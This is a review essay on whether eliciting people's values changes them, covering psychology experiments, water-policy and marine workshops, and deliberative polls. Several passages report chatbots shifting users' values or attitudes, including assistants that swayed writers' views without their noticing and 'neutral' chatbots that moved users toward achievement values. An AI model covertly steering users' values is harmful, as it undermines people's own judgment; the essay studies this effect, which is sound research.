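Chat may also be a poor medium for some of this work. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, argue that people find values hard to put into words, so text-based systems push them toward simpler preferences. They had 12 people keep diaries of unsuitable answers from AI research assistants, then work out in small groups which values were at risk and design better ways to respond. The groups proposed maps and sliders, and sometimes not using the AI. The workshops did not test whether people express their values better with maps or sliders than through chat.

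Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, used a game board instead, with no AI in the discussion. Their method is meant to help developers decide how an AI system should behave. They tested it on an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. The app estimates the risk of a flare-up and advises patients to manage at home, take medication or contact a professional.

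First, three colleagues from the researchers' institute discussed stories about patients using the app. They debated, for example, whether the app should send smokers to the doctor more often, since their symptoms are worse, or ignore lifestyle. The researchers drew ten values from this discussion, including patient autonomy, fairness and privacy. They then broke three of the values down into measurable factors, such as pain and stress for well-being.

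In a second workshop, a pharmacist, a pediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD chose the most important factors and placed them on the board in order. Each factor had a scale from 1 to 5. The participants put colored chips on each level to show which advice would be acceptable there, then considered how the factors combined. In an earlier pilot, participants decided that moderate pain normally called for medication, but that a patient not taking prescribed medicine should see a doctor instead.

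The board produced more specific answers than a value ranking would. When two factors pointed to different advice, the group wanted the app to follow the more cautious one. The participants also added shortness of breath, which was missing from the researchers' list and matters more than pain in this disease, and placed it among their top three factors. The workshop had only three participants, so it shows that the method can produce usable rules but not that other patients or doctors would accept them.

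The group also refused to let staff shortages limit a patient's care, although pressure on the health system was one of the three values they had been given. They refused partly because they believed shortages are uncommon in COPD care. One participant pointed out that cancer medicines run short more often. Ziegfeld and colleagues therefore recommend recording such assumptions with the rules, since the same people might set different limits if the assumptions were wrong.

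## Controlled experiments on individual reflection, with and without AI

Blair and colleagues' studies had no group that judged the test cases without going through the dialogue first. Controlled experiments provide a comparison by randomly assigning people to reflect on their values or do something else. Psychologists ran such experiments long before language models existed and found that a short exercise can change the values people report. It is harder to tell whether the change came from the participants' own reflection or from something the experimenter told them.

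### Showing people their own contradictions

The psychologist Milton Rokeach believed that people have contradictions among their values and attitudes that they never notice. His method, which psychologists call value self-confrontation, was meant to make people aware of them. In a 1971 paper, he contrasted it with two standard ways of changing minds: getting people to act against their views and showing them that others they care about think differently.

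*Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (McLellan, 1974) describes the main experiment. Students at Michigan State University ranked 18 values, such as freedom, equality and happiness, by personal importance. They then guessed how the average student there would rank them. Next, they saw how 298 students had actually ranked them, with freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter commented that students apparently cared more about their own freedom than about other people's.

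Participants then stated their position on the civil rights movement and saw a second table. Students who had taken part in civil rights demonstrations ranked equality fifth, slightly above freedom, while those who opposed the movement ranked equality 17th. The experimenter suggested that the opponents might be "indifferent to other people's freedom". Finally, participants compared their own rankings with these results and marked whether they were satisfied with how they had ranked each value. The control group only ranked the values.

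The table shows how many places, out of 18, each value rose on average after the session.

| Time since the session | Equality, confronted group | Equality, control group | Freedom, confronted group | Freedom, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 3–5 months | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 15–17 months | 2.7 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The effect on equality grew over time, even though the students had only one session. The confronted students also behaved differently outside the experiment. For example, more of them joined the NAACP, a civil rights organization.

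The rise in freedom's ranking is puzzling because the experimenter had criticized students for putting freedom so far above equality. One possible reason is that the first table listed values by average rank, and a value can come first in such a list even if the typical student ranks it fourth or fifth. Many participants would have seen that they ranked freedom lower than "Michigan State students" did, and may have moved it up to match. If so, they were responding to peer influence, one of the standard methods that Rokeach said he was not using.

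McLellan, who worked with Rokeach, tested which parts of the procedure mattered by assigning 300 students to a control group or to one of four versions of the session. One version was complete, and each of the other three left out one kind of information: the participant's own ranking, the rankings of other students, or the experimenter's interpretation. Four weeks later, the versions without the other students' rankings or without the interpretation had produced no significant change in how students ranked equality or freedom. The participant's own ranking seems to matter less, since Rokeach and McLellan had changed how people ranked these values in an earlier experiment without first asking for their own rankings.

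McLellan argues that people use their peers' rankings to check that the words on the list mean what they think, and that without the interpretation they would avoid facing the contradiction. But the students may simply have responded to a moral argument backed by social pressure, which would explain the results just as well. So we can't expect software that only points out conflicts between a person's choices and reasons to have the effects that Rokeach found. Software that also tells people what others think and what the conflict implies about their character may have those effects, but it would be persuading them.

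A later experiment that Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) describe in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* supports the simpler explanation. Maio and other researchers showed 175 British students an invented ranking of values and said it came from their peers. Each group saw a different part of Schwartz's circle on top: self-transcendence, self-enhancement, conservation or openness to change. The students compared the ranking with their own, read a short essay in favor of the top values and wrote about why their peers might hold them. Overall, the values at the top of the invented ranking rose and the opposite ones fell. The researchers assigned students to groups at random, so the groups should have started with similar values. Since the groups moved in opposite directions, they can't all have been discovering what they already cared about.

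Self-confrontation may still help people make a change they want. *Value self confrontation as a method to aid in weight loss* used an earlier finding, that people who succeed in losing weight value wisdom more than happiness, to confront overweight adults with their own value rankings. The study assigned 87 people to self-confrontation, a group discussion or no treatment. The confronted group lost the most weight over two months and kept it off for another year. Their rankings also shifted toward wisdom, which suggests that the change in values contributed to the weight loss. These participants probably welcomed the change, unlike a citizen who only wanted to tell the government what matters to them.

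### Giving reasons and explaining policies

In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) found that a question like "why is this important to you?" can change people's answers, even though it contains no information about anyone else. They proposed that many values are truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions. Someone who has never had to defend helpfulness may have no arguments ready, and their view of its importance could change when they look for some.

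In three experiments, Maio and Olson asked students to list their reasons for considering values such as helpfulness important or unimportant. In at least two, the comparison group listed reasons for liking or disliking various drinks. Listing reasons for the values changed the students' ratings of them, and Russo and colleagues report that the ratings rose. A consultation that asks people to rate a value, give reasons, and rate it again could therefore record a change caused by asking for reasons.

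Practice at giving reasons also makes a value more resistant to attack. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) had some students write reasons for equality and others write reasons against it. Both groups then read an essay attacking equality and wrote replies. Afterwards, they rated equality higher than a control group that did none of this. The difference was 0.57 standard deviations (d = 0.57), which is conventionally a medium effect. In a second experiment, reading 20 reasons supplied by somebody else also helped. People who have thought about a value may therefore hold on to it longer, but this doesn't mean they were right about it, since the exercise would presumably strengthen a prejudice in the same way.

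Analyzing their reasons can also mislead people about what they want. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) asked some students to analyze why they liked or disliked each poster in a set, then let all the students choose one to take home. Weeks later, those who had analyzed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters. The researchers think people have trouble identifying the real causes of their feelings and focus on whatever is easy to put into words. A resident who loves a view across the fields might similarly write about electricity prices because prices are easier to discuss.

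People tend to overestimate how well they understand things such as zippers and toilets until they have to explain them, a tendency psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) applied this idea to politics. Americans rated how well they understood policies such as a national flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and how strongly they supported or opposed them. After explaining step by step how a policy would produce its effects, they rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. In another experiment, people who listed reasons for their position did not become more moderate.

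Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated two of these experiments in three new studies with about 1,000 people in total. Explaining a policy again lowered people's confidence that they understood it, but their positions did not become more moderate. An elicitor can therefore ask for explanations to find out whether someone's stance rests on a poor understanding of the policy, but shouldn't expect this to bring opposing sides closer. Neither team measured values, and someone who realizes that they can't explain a flat tax may still care about fairness as much as before.

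### How long the changes last

Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments, all using Schwartz's theory, that tried to change how important people consider different values. Nearly all reported a significant change, usually small to medium. The methods ranged from showing bicultural students pictures of Western or Chinese culture to asking people to think about their own death. The review may overstate how often such attempts work, because it left out unpublished studies, which more often report no effect. Most participants were students, and 14 of the experiments tried only to strengthen self-transcendence values, which concern other people's welfare, so we know less about whether people can be led to care more about tradition or power.

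Few of these studies checked whether the change lasted. Arieli and coauthors did, after giving Israeli students a 30-minute exercise about caring for others. The students read that people are kinder than most of us assume, recalled a time when they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade others that kindness matters. The comparison group did a similar exercise about personality. The effect was still 0.43 four weeks later, compared with 0.53 in a separate group tested right after the exercise. In a Japanese study, 140 women thought about how they would feel if they achieved each of their values. Many values became more important to them at first, but after three months only protecting the environment, social justice and social order were still rated higher.

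Russo and colleagues consider lasting change an unsolved question. Rokeach's results, which lasted much longer, predate the period they covered. Bardi and Goodwin theorize that a song or a news story can briefly bring a value to mind, but that the effect fades unless the cue is repeated or the person consciously reconsiders their priorities. Both successful exercises made people think hard about particular values, so their results fit this theory. The results also fit the view that persuasion lasts longer when people have to supply the arguments themselves.

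### A conversation in which the AI recommends nothing

In all of these experiments on values, the researchers chose which values people should think about. *Deflecting the Value Compass* tested what happens when a language model helps people think through a decision without naming any values or taking a side. The researchers preregistered the study and recruited 200 American adults. In each of three rounds, participants read a dilemma that someone had posted online, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a different third of a 57-item Schwartz questionnaire.

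The three dilemmas set a person's own interests against those of others:

- Someone has an offer of a better-paid job in another city, but their partner likes living where they are.
- An 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, while his stepfather wants him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation.
- A 23-year-old has signed a lease two hours away, although he pays half the rent at home and does most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability.

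The groups differed only in the second round. In that round, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each, before writing their advice. The researchers instructed all three models to be a "thinking partner" and never to recommend an action or argue for a value. Each conversation began with the same message, which asked what was worth considering, and participants then typed whatever they liked. They could move on after five messages or ten minutes. The remaining 50 people read a fixed text of about 350 words on the same screen. The researchers wrote this text by combining answers from the three models, and it only restated considerations already in the dilemma.

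To measure the change, the researchers first subtracted each person's average rating from their scores, because someone who rates everything highly has not expressed any priorities. They then calculated a score for personal focus:

(4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Each multiplier is the number of questionnaire items for that group of values. A positive score means that a person prioritizes values about their own interests over values about their relations with others. Someone with scores of 0.2 for openness, −0.8 for self-enhancement, −0.1 for conservation and 0.5 for self-transcendence would get −0.43. The four groups of participants began with averages between −0.29 and −0.47, so on average each group prioritized values about relations with others.

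Personal focus rose more after the conversations than after reading the fixed text, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT (d = 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (d = 0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (d = 0.37). These effects are about as large as those in Russo and colleagues' review of attempts to change people's values. On average, people in the three AI groups now gave slight priority to personal values.

Given the formula, more than half of the total shift came from self-enhancement (the values of achievement and power), which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the comparison group. Concern for others fell in relative terms, but its raw ratings barely changed. Participants gave success more weight relative to concern for others, which can reorder a value ranking.

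In the third round, which had a new dilemma and no AI, the differences between the conversation groups and the comparison group were close to zero (−0.06 to 0.08), but the conversation groups had not fully returned to their starting point. Their scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points while the comparison group's rose by 0.11, so the comparison group accounted for about a third of the narrowing. Its scores moved toward personal focus in every round, perhaps because of the dilemmas or the repeated questionnaires.

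The new dilemma also makes the fading harder to interpret, because either the passage of time or the change of topic could explain it. The conversation about the job offer may have affected how people weighed values in that decision, and that effect might still have been there if the researchers had asked about the same job again. The study shows that the shift did not carry over to the next problem, but it doesn't show that people changed their minds back about the first one.

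Participants rated all three models favorably, but their ratings did not significantly predict how much their values shifted. Seven ratings, including trust, likability and response quality, together explained only 7.5% of the variation in the shift. Participants also borrowed from the conversation in their advice, which shared more words and ideas with their own chatbot's messages than with messages the same chatbot had sent to someone else about the same dilemma. But people who borrowed more did not shift more, so borrowing does not explain the change in values. Participants' advice also did not become more alike.

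### What the fixed text isolates

The shift could have come from considering the dilemmas, writing advice, filling in the questionnaire again or reading something written by an AI. The comparison group, which read a fixed text, did all of these things too, so the difference between the groups must come from something about the live conversation.

The conversation still differed from the fixed text in several ways. It took 3.7 minutes longer, and participants had to put their own thoughts into words. Unlike the fixed text, the models could also raise considerations that the dilemma did not mention. Any of these differences could have caused the shift. A fairer comparison would have some people read the full transcript of another person's conversation for the same length of time, and others write about the dilemma on their own.

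No group went through the second round without any AI, so we don't know whether the fixed text itself moved people's values. The full effect of using AI is larger than the reported figures if the text moved people toward personal focus, and smaller if it moved them away from it. We also don't know whether a human partner, or ten minutes of thinking alone, would have had the same effect as a chatbot, since people may become more sympathetic to ambition just by thinking longer about somebody's job offer.

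Another explanation, the researchers suggest, is that commercial language models favor the values of Western, educated and wealthy societies, including personal achievement. Other studies have found this tendency in what models write, and it would explain why three companies' models moved people in the same direction. But the researchers compared the wording of the models' replies, not the values in them. To test the idea, they could count how often each model mentioned career or family and check whether participants who heard more about careers shifted further.

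Whichever explanation is right, a ranking of values taken straight after a chatbot conversation may partly reflect the conversation. The researchers recommend measuring values before the conversation, measuring them separately from it, or asking again later.

### Chatbots that try to persuade

In other experiments, researchers have instructed chatbots to change people's minds. *Deflecting the Value Compass* discusses a study by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with such a chatbot shifted people's moral judgments, and the shift lasted two weeks. Neutral chats on an unrelated subject had no effect. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing, so these impressions would not have helped them notice the persuasion.

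Like the neutral chats in that study, the "thinking partner" had no assigned side, but it did discuss the dilemma. Any conversation about a moral problem may shift people somewhat by directing their attention, while a lasting effect may require a deliberate argument. The two studies can't confirm this, since one measured verdicts on moral questions and the other measured values.

An AI can also sway people while appearing only to help them write. *Deflecting the Value Compass* discusses experiments in which people wrote about a debated issue with an assistant that favored one side. Their attitudes later leaned the same way. Most of them did not notice the influence, and warnings did not reduce it. The same suggestions moved attitudes more when they came from an interactive assistant than when they were presented as fixed text.

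A resident who uses a chatbot to help write out their reasons when responding to a consultation would be in much the same position. But these experiments measured attitudes on a particular issue, so they do not show whether people's values changed.

### Telling clarification from influence

Suppose a city uses a chatbot to help residents rank freedom and safety before it writes new lockdown rules. If many residents rank freedom higher after the conversation, the city needs to know whether the chatbot helped them express what they already cared about or gave them a new opinion. The city can check whether the change lasts, whether everyone moves in the same direction, and whether residents later agree with their new ranking.

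A ranking that reverts within a week is a poor basis for policy, even if the person gave it sincerely. Lasting longer does not necessarily make it a good basis, because the effects of outside influence can last too. Rokeach's students kept their new rankings for more than a year after an experimenter suggested that people like them might be selfish, and a persuasive chatbot still affected Teng and colleagues' participants after two weeks. When the city asks people a second time, it should also ask about the same decision, or its results will be ambiguous in the same way as those of the thinking-partner study.

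The direction of change is more informative, provided there is a comparison group. Suppose 200 residents talk to the chatbot and 200 others spend the same time answering written questions. In the written group, 24 people move freedom above safety and 24 move it below, as we would expect from ordinary wavering. In the chatbot group, 60 move it above and 16 move it below. This net shift of 44 people toward freedom is evidence that something in the conversation pushed residents that way.

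A push in a common direction may still be proper. Perhaps most people forget their own interests when they think about public policy, and the chatbot reminded them. The city could check this by randomly assigning residents chatbots from different companies, or chatbots that raise the considerations in different orders. If the results depend on which chatbot a resident got, the chatbot is influencing them. However, three models agreed in the thinking-partner study, so agreement between models could also mean that they share a bias.

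People's views may also shift in no common direction without becoming clearer. A chatbot that flatters people might make supporters of freedom keener on freedom and supporters of safety keener on safety, so that everyone became more extreme while the average stayed the same. To detect this, the city would have to compare how far individuals moved from their starting points, as well as the averages.

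Later endorsement comes closest to what the city wants to know, because it leaves the decision to the resident. Rokeach asked students whether they were satisfied with their rankings minutes after criticizing those rankings to make them dissatisfied. It would be better to wait a week and ask without AI. The city could show residents both of their rankings, without saying which came first, and ask which one they want to submit. If the chatbot had led most people to rank freedom higher, the city should tell them so before they choose.

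Philosophers disagree about how much weight such an endorsement deserves. Bortolotti's *The Epistemic Benefits of Reason Giving* contrasts Richard Moran's view with an objection from psychologists. Moran holds that people have authority over an attitude when they form it by considering their reasons. On this view, a resident who thinks the matter over and chooses the new ranking has made it their own. Psychologists reply that the attitudes people report after giving reasons often match neither their earlier attitudes nor their later behavior. The city can partly test this by adding a new policy question to the follow-up and checking which ranking better predicts the resident's answer.

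## Workshops measured before and after a discussion of values

A chatbot questions residents one at a time, while in a workshop they also hear what matters to other people and why. Organizers can ask the same question before and after the discussion to see whether anyone's answer changed. The studies that have done this used software only to collect and add up answers, if they used any, so they show what a conversation about values does without AI.

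### Two Dutch workshops on water policy

A plan to stop heavy rain from flooding the streets of Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, had been stuck for more than a decade. Widening a river upstream of the city required land from farmers and other owners, and everyone involved argued about their own interests. *Value Deliberation* (Pigmans, 2020) uses this case to explain why people might understand each other better if they talked about values instead.

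Pigmans tested the idea in two workshops in the spring of 2017. Six people connected to a water research institute discussed sinking land, and ten employees of a regional water board discussed medicines that end up in the water system. Both workshops followed the same steps:

1. Participants started from a list of policy options, added two of their own, and collected arguments for and against each.
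2. Each person ranked the options in secret.
3. They wrote down the values they thought relevant to each option, then discussed why they had chosen them and whether everyone agreed.
4. They ranked the same options again, discussed the differences and filled in a short survey.

The facilitators did not define "value", so the lists included whole sentences as well as worries such as harm to the economy. The water board's employees argued most about "Gaia", the idea that the earth is a single living system. They told stories about their children's future and their elderly parents, and several said the subject had become personal only then.

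All six participants in the workshop on sinking land changed their rankings of the five options, which the table labels A to E.

| Participant | Before the discussion | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C D B A E | C B A D E |
| 2 | C D B A E | C B A D E |
| 3 | C D B A E | C D E A B |
| 4 | C A B E D | C B A D E |
| 5 | C B A E D | B C A E D |
| 6 | C B A E D | C B A D E |

Pigmans combined the rankings with a Borda count. With five options, each person's first choice gets five points, their second choice four, and so on down to one. These are the totals:

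| Option | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| C | 30 | 29 |
| B | 20 | 22 |
| A | 16 | 17 |
| D | 15 | 13 |
| E | 9 | 9 |

The group's order was C, B, A, D, E both before and after the discussion. Option E's total stayed at nine points even though some participants changed where they ranked it. Participant 3 raised it by two places, and participants 4 and 6 each lowered it by one.

Individual rankings changed after the discussion, even though the group result stayed the same. Before the discussion, no participant had given the order C, B, A, D, E. Afterward, four of the six did, while participant 3 moved in the opposite direction and put B last.

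In the workshop on medicines, the group result changed too. Nine of the ten participants have two recorded rankings of the six options, and eight of them changed their order. Option A fell from first to third, dropping from 47 points to 33, and C moved into first. Of the seven people who had put A first, six later put another option first. Ordinary wavering is unlikely to explain that many switches, so something during the session probably changed their minds.

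The new winner depends on the method of counting. C came first with 42 points and D second with 37, but D would have won a simple majority vote because five of the nine participants now had it as their first choice.

Thirteen of the 16 participants reported new insights. This is a weak measure because the organizers were asking about a session they had designed to provide insights. The participants' explanations are more useful. One water board employee had first answered from the authority's point of view and then thought about society. Another had begun by asking "what is the most practical to do?" and came to feel the whole approach was wrong. At the other workshop, a participant said the discussion had made the urgency of the problem clearer.

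These are three different kinds of change: a new role, a new standard for judging the options, and a new belief about the facts. The rankings don't show which kind occurred, because participants ranked policies, not values. Pigmans concludes that discussing values can change people's preferences among policies, and the second workshop gives some support for this. Neither workshop measured whether anyone's values changed. The participants in each workshop were colleagues, who may find it easier to talk openly than farmers and officials who distrust each other.

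### Sixty-one groups in Rotterdam

In July 2017, Pigmans used the same method at a citizens' summit in Rotterdam, where residents discussed how to keep the city stable after terrorist attacks in Paris. Each group of three to nine people wrote its own question, proposed four solutions and ranked them. The groups then discussed values for part of an 80-minute session and ranked the solutions again. Sixty-one groups produced usable data.

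To measure agreement, Pigmans calculated how closely each person's ranking matched the ranking that best represented their group. A score of 1 means everyone in the group gave the same ranking. A score of about 0.66 means the average member would have to swap one pair of neighboring solutions to match the group's ranking. The average score was 0.61 before the discussion and 0.63 after it.

Although this overall change was tiny, many rankings shifted. In 39% of the groups, members' rankings became more alike, and in about a third they became less alike. Twenty-three percent of participants changed their first choice. Agreement rose from 0.54 to 0.61 in groups of seven or more and fell from 0.69 to 0.67 in groups of five or fewer. Pigmans suggests that large groups benefit more from a structured discussion, but they also started with more disagreement, so they had more room to converge.

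In the 380 completed surveys, 72% of participants said they understood other people's perspectives better. The figure was about 81% in groups whose rankings had moved apart and 64% in groups whose rankings had moved closer together. Participants did not have to come to agree with others to feel they understood them better, so an organizer who judged the discussions by agreement alone would have missed many that participants learned from.

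Pigmans also ran an online version for people who work on port cities, such as planners, museum staff and port officials. Forty registered and spent four weeks discussing scenarios for the year 2050, using colors as names so that nobody could see who outranked whom. Thirty percent changed their first choice, so people evidently change their minds even when they don't know whose argument they are reading. However, the two events differed too much to say whether anonymity had an effect.

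### How much to pay for a protected sea

Economists often value things that have no market price by asking people what they would pay for them. *Beyond rationality towards reasonableness* summarizes two objections to this method. The first is that people answer alone and as consumers, although they share what is being valued with many others, including future generations. The second is that the answer is a single sum, which hides the reasons for and against a policy. Deliberative monetary valuation is meant to address both objections by having people discuss the matter before they name a sum.

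In *The impact of information, value-deliberation and group-based decision-making on values*, Kenter, Jobstvogt and colleagues (2016) used this method when the British government was planning new marine protected areas. They surveyed 1,683 divers and sea anglers online, then ran 11 workshops of about four hours each with 130 people. Ninety-five people took part in both phases.

The survey described imaginary sites by their habitat, wildlife, wrecks, fishing restrictions, distance from home and other features. For each of four sites, participants said how much they would give, between £0 and £40, in a single donation to a local trust that would protect it. Workshop participants repeated this task four times, twice answering for themselves and twice as a group. In the group rounds, they discussed what would be a fair donation to ask of divers and anglers, then agreed on a sum or voted.

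Each workshop began with about 40 minutes of information. Participants heard a short presentation on the government's plans and discussed marine habitats and species using photographs. They then valued four sites, first alone and then as a group.

Participants spent the next 40 minutes discussing values. They thought of their favorite places by the sea and told each other about an important experience there. An atheist diver compared an underwater scene to a cathedral and recalled coming out of the water crying. An angler described taking children fishing, including a 17-year-old who had been to the beach only twice in his life. Participants then received a "values compass", a sheet listing 56 values from Schwartz's theory. They marked the five most important to them and discussed how these related to their stories, to marine protection and to the sums they had named so far. "Enjoying life"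 and "protecting the environment" were by far the most popular. Finally, participants valued four new sites, again alone and then as a group.

| When participants answered | What they named | Average | Change from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online survey | Own donation | £8.86 | – |
| After the information | Own donation | £9.22 | +4% |
| After the information | Fair donation, as a group | £5.72 | −35% |
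| After the stories and compass | Own donation | £7.28 | −18% |
| After the stories and compass | Fair donation, as a group | £4.30 | −51% |

These averages come from only 52 people. Kenter and colleagues excluded the other 43 because they had protested against the task at some stage. The most common protest was that the money should come from taxes or another source, and the share of participants making it rose from 15% in the survey to 26% in the first part of the workshop. The averages may therefore exclude some of the people whose views the workshop affected most.

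Although the sums fell, the discussion seems to have made participants' context-specific preferences more precise, and they do not seem to have cared less about the sea. In the survey, they offered about the same for nearly every habitat, but in the workshops their offers depended much more on the habitat. They also gave more weight to bans on dredging and trawling, became more critical of sites that would shut out some divers or anglers, and pointed out that they could spend each pound only once.

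Participants felt much more confident about their workshop answers than about their survey answers. Most wanted officials to use the workshop answers, and most of that majority preferred the ones they had reached as a group. However, four hours of discussion would be likely to make people more confident whether or not their answers improved.

A finding that is harder to dismiss draws on the online survey, in which participants had rated how much these places contributed to their lives, for example by clearing their heads or making them feel connected to nature. Those ratings predicted the sums they supported in the group valuations, but not the sums they named individually. Kenter and colleagues infer that the group answers better reflected people's well-being. The link may be weaker than it looks, because about a third of the group answers came from consensus decisions, in which everyone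 recorded the same sum, and the statistical model did not account for this.

### Whether broad values moved as well

Unlike the Dutch workshops, the marine study also measured participants' broad values before and after the discussion. Participants rated nine statements from −1 (opposed to my values) to 8, first in the online survey and again at the workshop. Three statements were about power and wealth, three about other people, and three about nature.

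Excluding the item on wealth, which the researchers dropped, the average rating for authority and influence fell from 2.86 to 2.25 (roughly 0.4 standard deviations). The average for social justice, equality and peace fell from 4.85 to 4.46 (roughly 0.3 standard deviations). The ratings for nature barely moved (5.02 and 5.07), so nature gained importance relative to the rest.

Broad values fell by 0.4 standard deviations, which is more than one would expect from Kenter's Deliberative Value Formation model after a short workshop. Some of the fall could reflect how people wanted to appear, since they may be less willing to rate authority highly after an afternoon of stories about seals and first fish. Kenter and colleagues argue that participants were not generally trying to look good, because those whose friends and family supported conservation named lower sums in the workshops, not higher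 ones. But that argument concerns the donations, and people could still have adjusted their value ratings to suit the group.

*Shared values and deliberative valuation*, by Kenter, Bryce and colleagues, leaves open whether participants' values changed, whether they formed new ones, or whether the setting brought to mind a different set of values they already held.

A discussion in Alaska produced smaller changes. *Values shift in response to social learning through deliberation about protected areas* (Andrade, van Riper and colleagues, 2023) studied 35 residents of the region around Denali National Park. For four weeks, they wrote to each other online about the benefits of the landscape, the threats to it, their own values and what they had learned. They answered the same survey questions about values months before the discussion and again after it.

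Despite the paper's title, average scores for the 12 broad values hardly shifted, with none moving by more than 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Residents' ratings of what they valued about the local landscape moved a little more. For instance, the rating for its intact ecosystems fell from 4.66 to 4.34, and that for its spiritual importance rose from 3.94 to 4.23.

Andrade and colleagues base their conclusion on changes in individuals' answers. They calculated the distance between each person's two sets of answers, marking it positive if the ratings rose overall and negative if they fell. People who reported being more engaged in the discussion shifted more toward valuing the landscape, and those who had related it to their lives outside the forum shifted more toward concern for others and nature. However, people's answers can also vary randomly between surveys, and nobody answered the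 survey twice without joining the discussion. With only 35 people, the links to learning are suggestive at best.

The Alaskan discussion is better evidence of what people learned about each other. Many were surprised by how much they had in common with residents of other towns. One admitted sorting people into those who wanted development, those who wanted preservation and those in between, and had found reality more complicated. *Broad values as the basis for understanding deliberation about protected area management* (Goodson, van Riper and colleagues, 2024), from the same project, adds that people with similar values can want quite different futures for the land. Finding shared values may therefore improve relations without settling what to do.

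### Separating the possible causes

A change in answers between the two measurements could come from the discussion of values, but it could also come from new information, the passing of time, repeated questioning or social pressure.

The marine study best separates the effect of information from the effect of discussion, because participants named their own donations after the presentation and before anyone told a story. The average donation rose by only 36 pence, so the presentation alone does not explain the later fall. But participants heard more facts after that, such as divers' descriptions of the seabed after a trawler has passed, so information could still explain some of the later change. The Dutch workshops also presented the arguments for and against each option before the first ranking, and they have the same limitation.

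Time matters most where months passed between the measurements, as in Alaska and between the marine survey and the workshops, because anything in the news could have affected the answers. Outside events are unlikely to explain changes within a single workshop, but participants still had longer to think. Kenter and colleagues acknowledge that the group sums may have been lower partly because people were considering the same four sites a second time.

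Neither the Dutch workshops nor the marine study had a comparison group, so repeated questioning or ordinary wavering could explain any changes in people's answers. Dietz, Stern and Dan (2009) included a comparison group in *How Deliberation Affects Stated Willingness to Pay*. They asked people what they would pay to reduce carbon dioxide emissions, either after a structured group discussion or without one. The discussion had no effect on the average or median amount.

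Discussion did affect what people thought about. Those who had talked in groups considered more issues, mostly ones that matter in judging a public policy, while those who only filled in the survey considered ones that matter in deciding whether to give to a charity. As with the Borda totals, the overall figure was the same despite differences underneath. This was one experiment on a different subject, so it doesn't show that the fall in the marine study was spurious. But it does mean we can't assume that discussion lowers the sums people offer, or that a stable average shows discussion had no effect.

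Social pressure can work in several ways. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, distinguishes homogenization, in which members' opinions become more alike, from polarization, in which the group's average moves toward the nearer extreme, and from domination by some members. The Rotterdam results count against strong homogenization, since agreement within groups rose by only 0.02. This evidence is stronger because the tablet at each table displayed the group's combined ranking right after the first vote, which gave people something to conform to. All of Pigmans's events used secret rankings, which remove the embarrassment of disagreeing in public but do not stop a persuasive colleague from changing minds.

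In the marine workshops, the pressure was more direct. While a group was settling on a fair donation, one angler said, "You've talked me up to £20 but I'm not going up to £40!" The order of the tasks also let group opinion influence the individual answers, because participants heard their group settle on lower sums before they named their own donations again. The fall from £9.22 to £7.28 could therefore be partly due to participants remembering those sums, rather than to the stories and the compass.

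Even specialists may move toward the views of others in a group. Eriksson, van Riper and colleagues (2019), in *Social learning as a link between the individual and the collective*, surveyed 25 experts who met to discuss what "social values" means. Three said afterward that they had changed their definition. The changes were slight and went toward definitions that others held more firmly. People with a weaker grasp of the concept were more likely to change. They may have learned from the others or deferred to them. Only seven people answered the survey after the meeting, and it covered how they defined a term, not what they valued.

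None of these designs isolates the effect of discussing values. In the marine study, the discussion always came last, after the information, the first group decision and two earlier rounds of questions in the workshop. The group valuations also changed the question from what participants would give to what would be fair to ask of others, and a person might answer £9 to the first and £5 to the second on the same day without any discussion.

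A clearer test would randomly assign each workshop to spend the 40 minutes on stories and the compass, on more facts about the sea, or on a break. Everyone would then answer the same question about the same sites, alone and in secret, before hearing what the group thought. If answers changed only in the workshops that used stories and the compass, the discussion of values would be the likely cause. The researchers would also have to repeat the questions some weeks later to see whether any change lasted. Kenter, Bryce and colleagues list as an open question whether the values people express in such workshops endure.

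## Deliberative polls and citizens' juries

Only divers and anglers took part in the marine workshops, and nobody answered the same questions without attending. Organizers of a deliberative poll recruit a random sample of the public instead, and they often survey a comparison group that never deliberates. The first one took place in Manchester in April 1994, when 301 people from across Britain met to discuss crime, as Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell describe in *Considered Opinions*. A typical poll has five steps:

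1. A committee of people who disagree about an issue checks a briefing booklet that gives arguments for and against each proposal.
2. The organizers survey a random sample of the public about the issue before any participant has seen the booklet.
3. Participants meet, usually for a weekend, in small groups that the organizers put together at random. A moderator makes sure that each group covers the arguments on every side.
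4. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with opposing views.
5. Participants answer the original survey again in private.

A citizens' jury is smaller than a deliberative poll, with up to about two dozen members who try to agree on recommendations. A deliberative poll does not require agreement, so participants never have to announce a final position to their group.

### America in One Room

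In September 2019, 523 registered voters from around the United States completed a weekend of deliberation in Dallas. In groups of about 13, they discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. In surveys before and after the weekend, they rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, compare them with 844 voters who only answered the surveys.

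Twenty-six of the proposals divided the parties sharply, with many Democrats at one end of the scale and many Republicans at the other. On 22 of these, the parties' average ratings were closer after the weekend. The table shows the averages for five of the 26.

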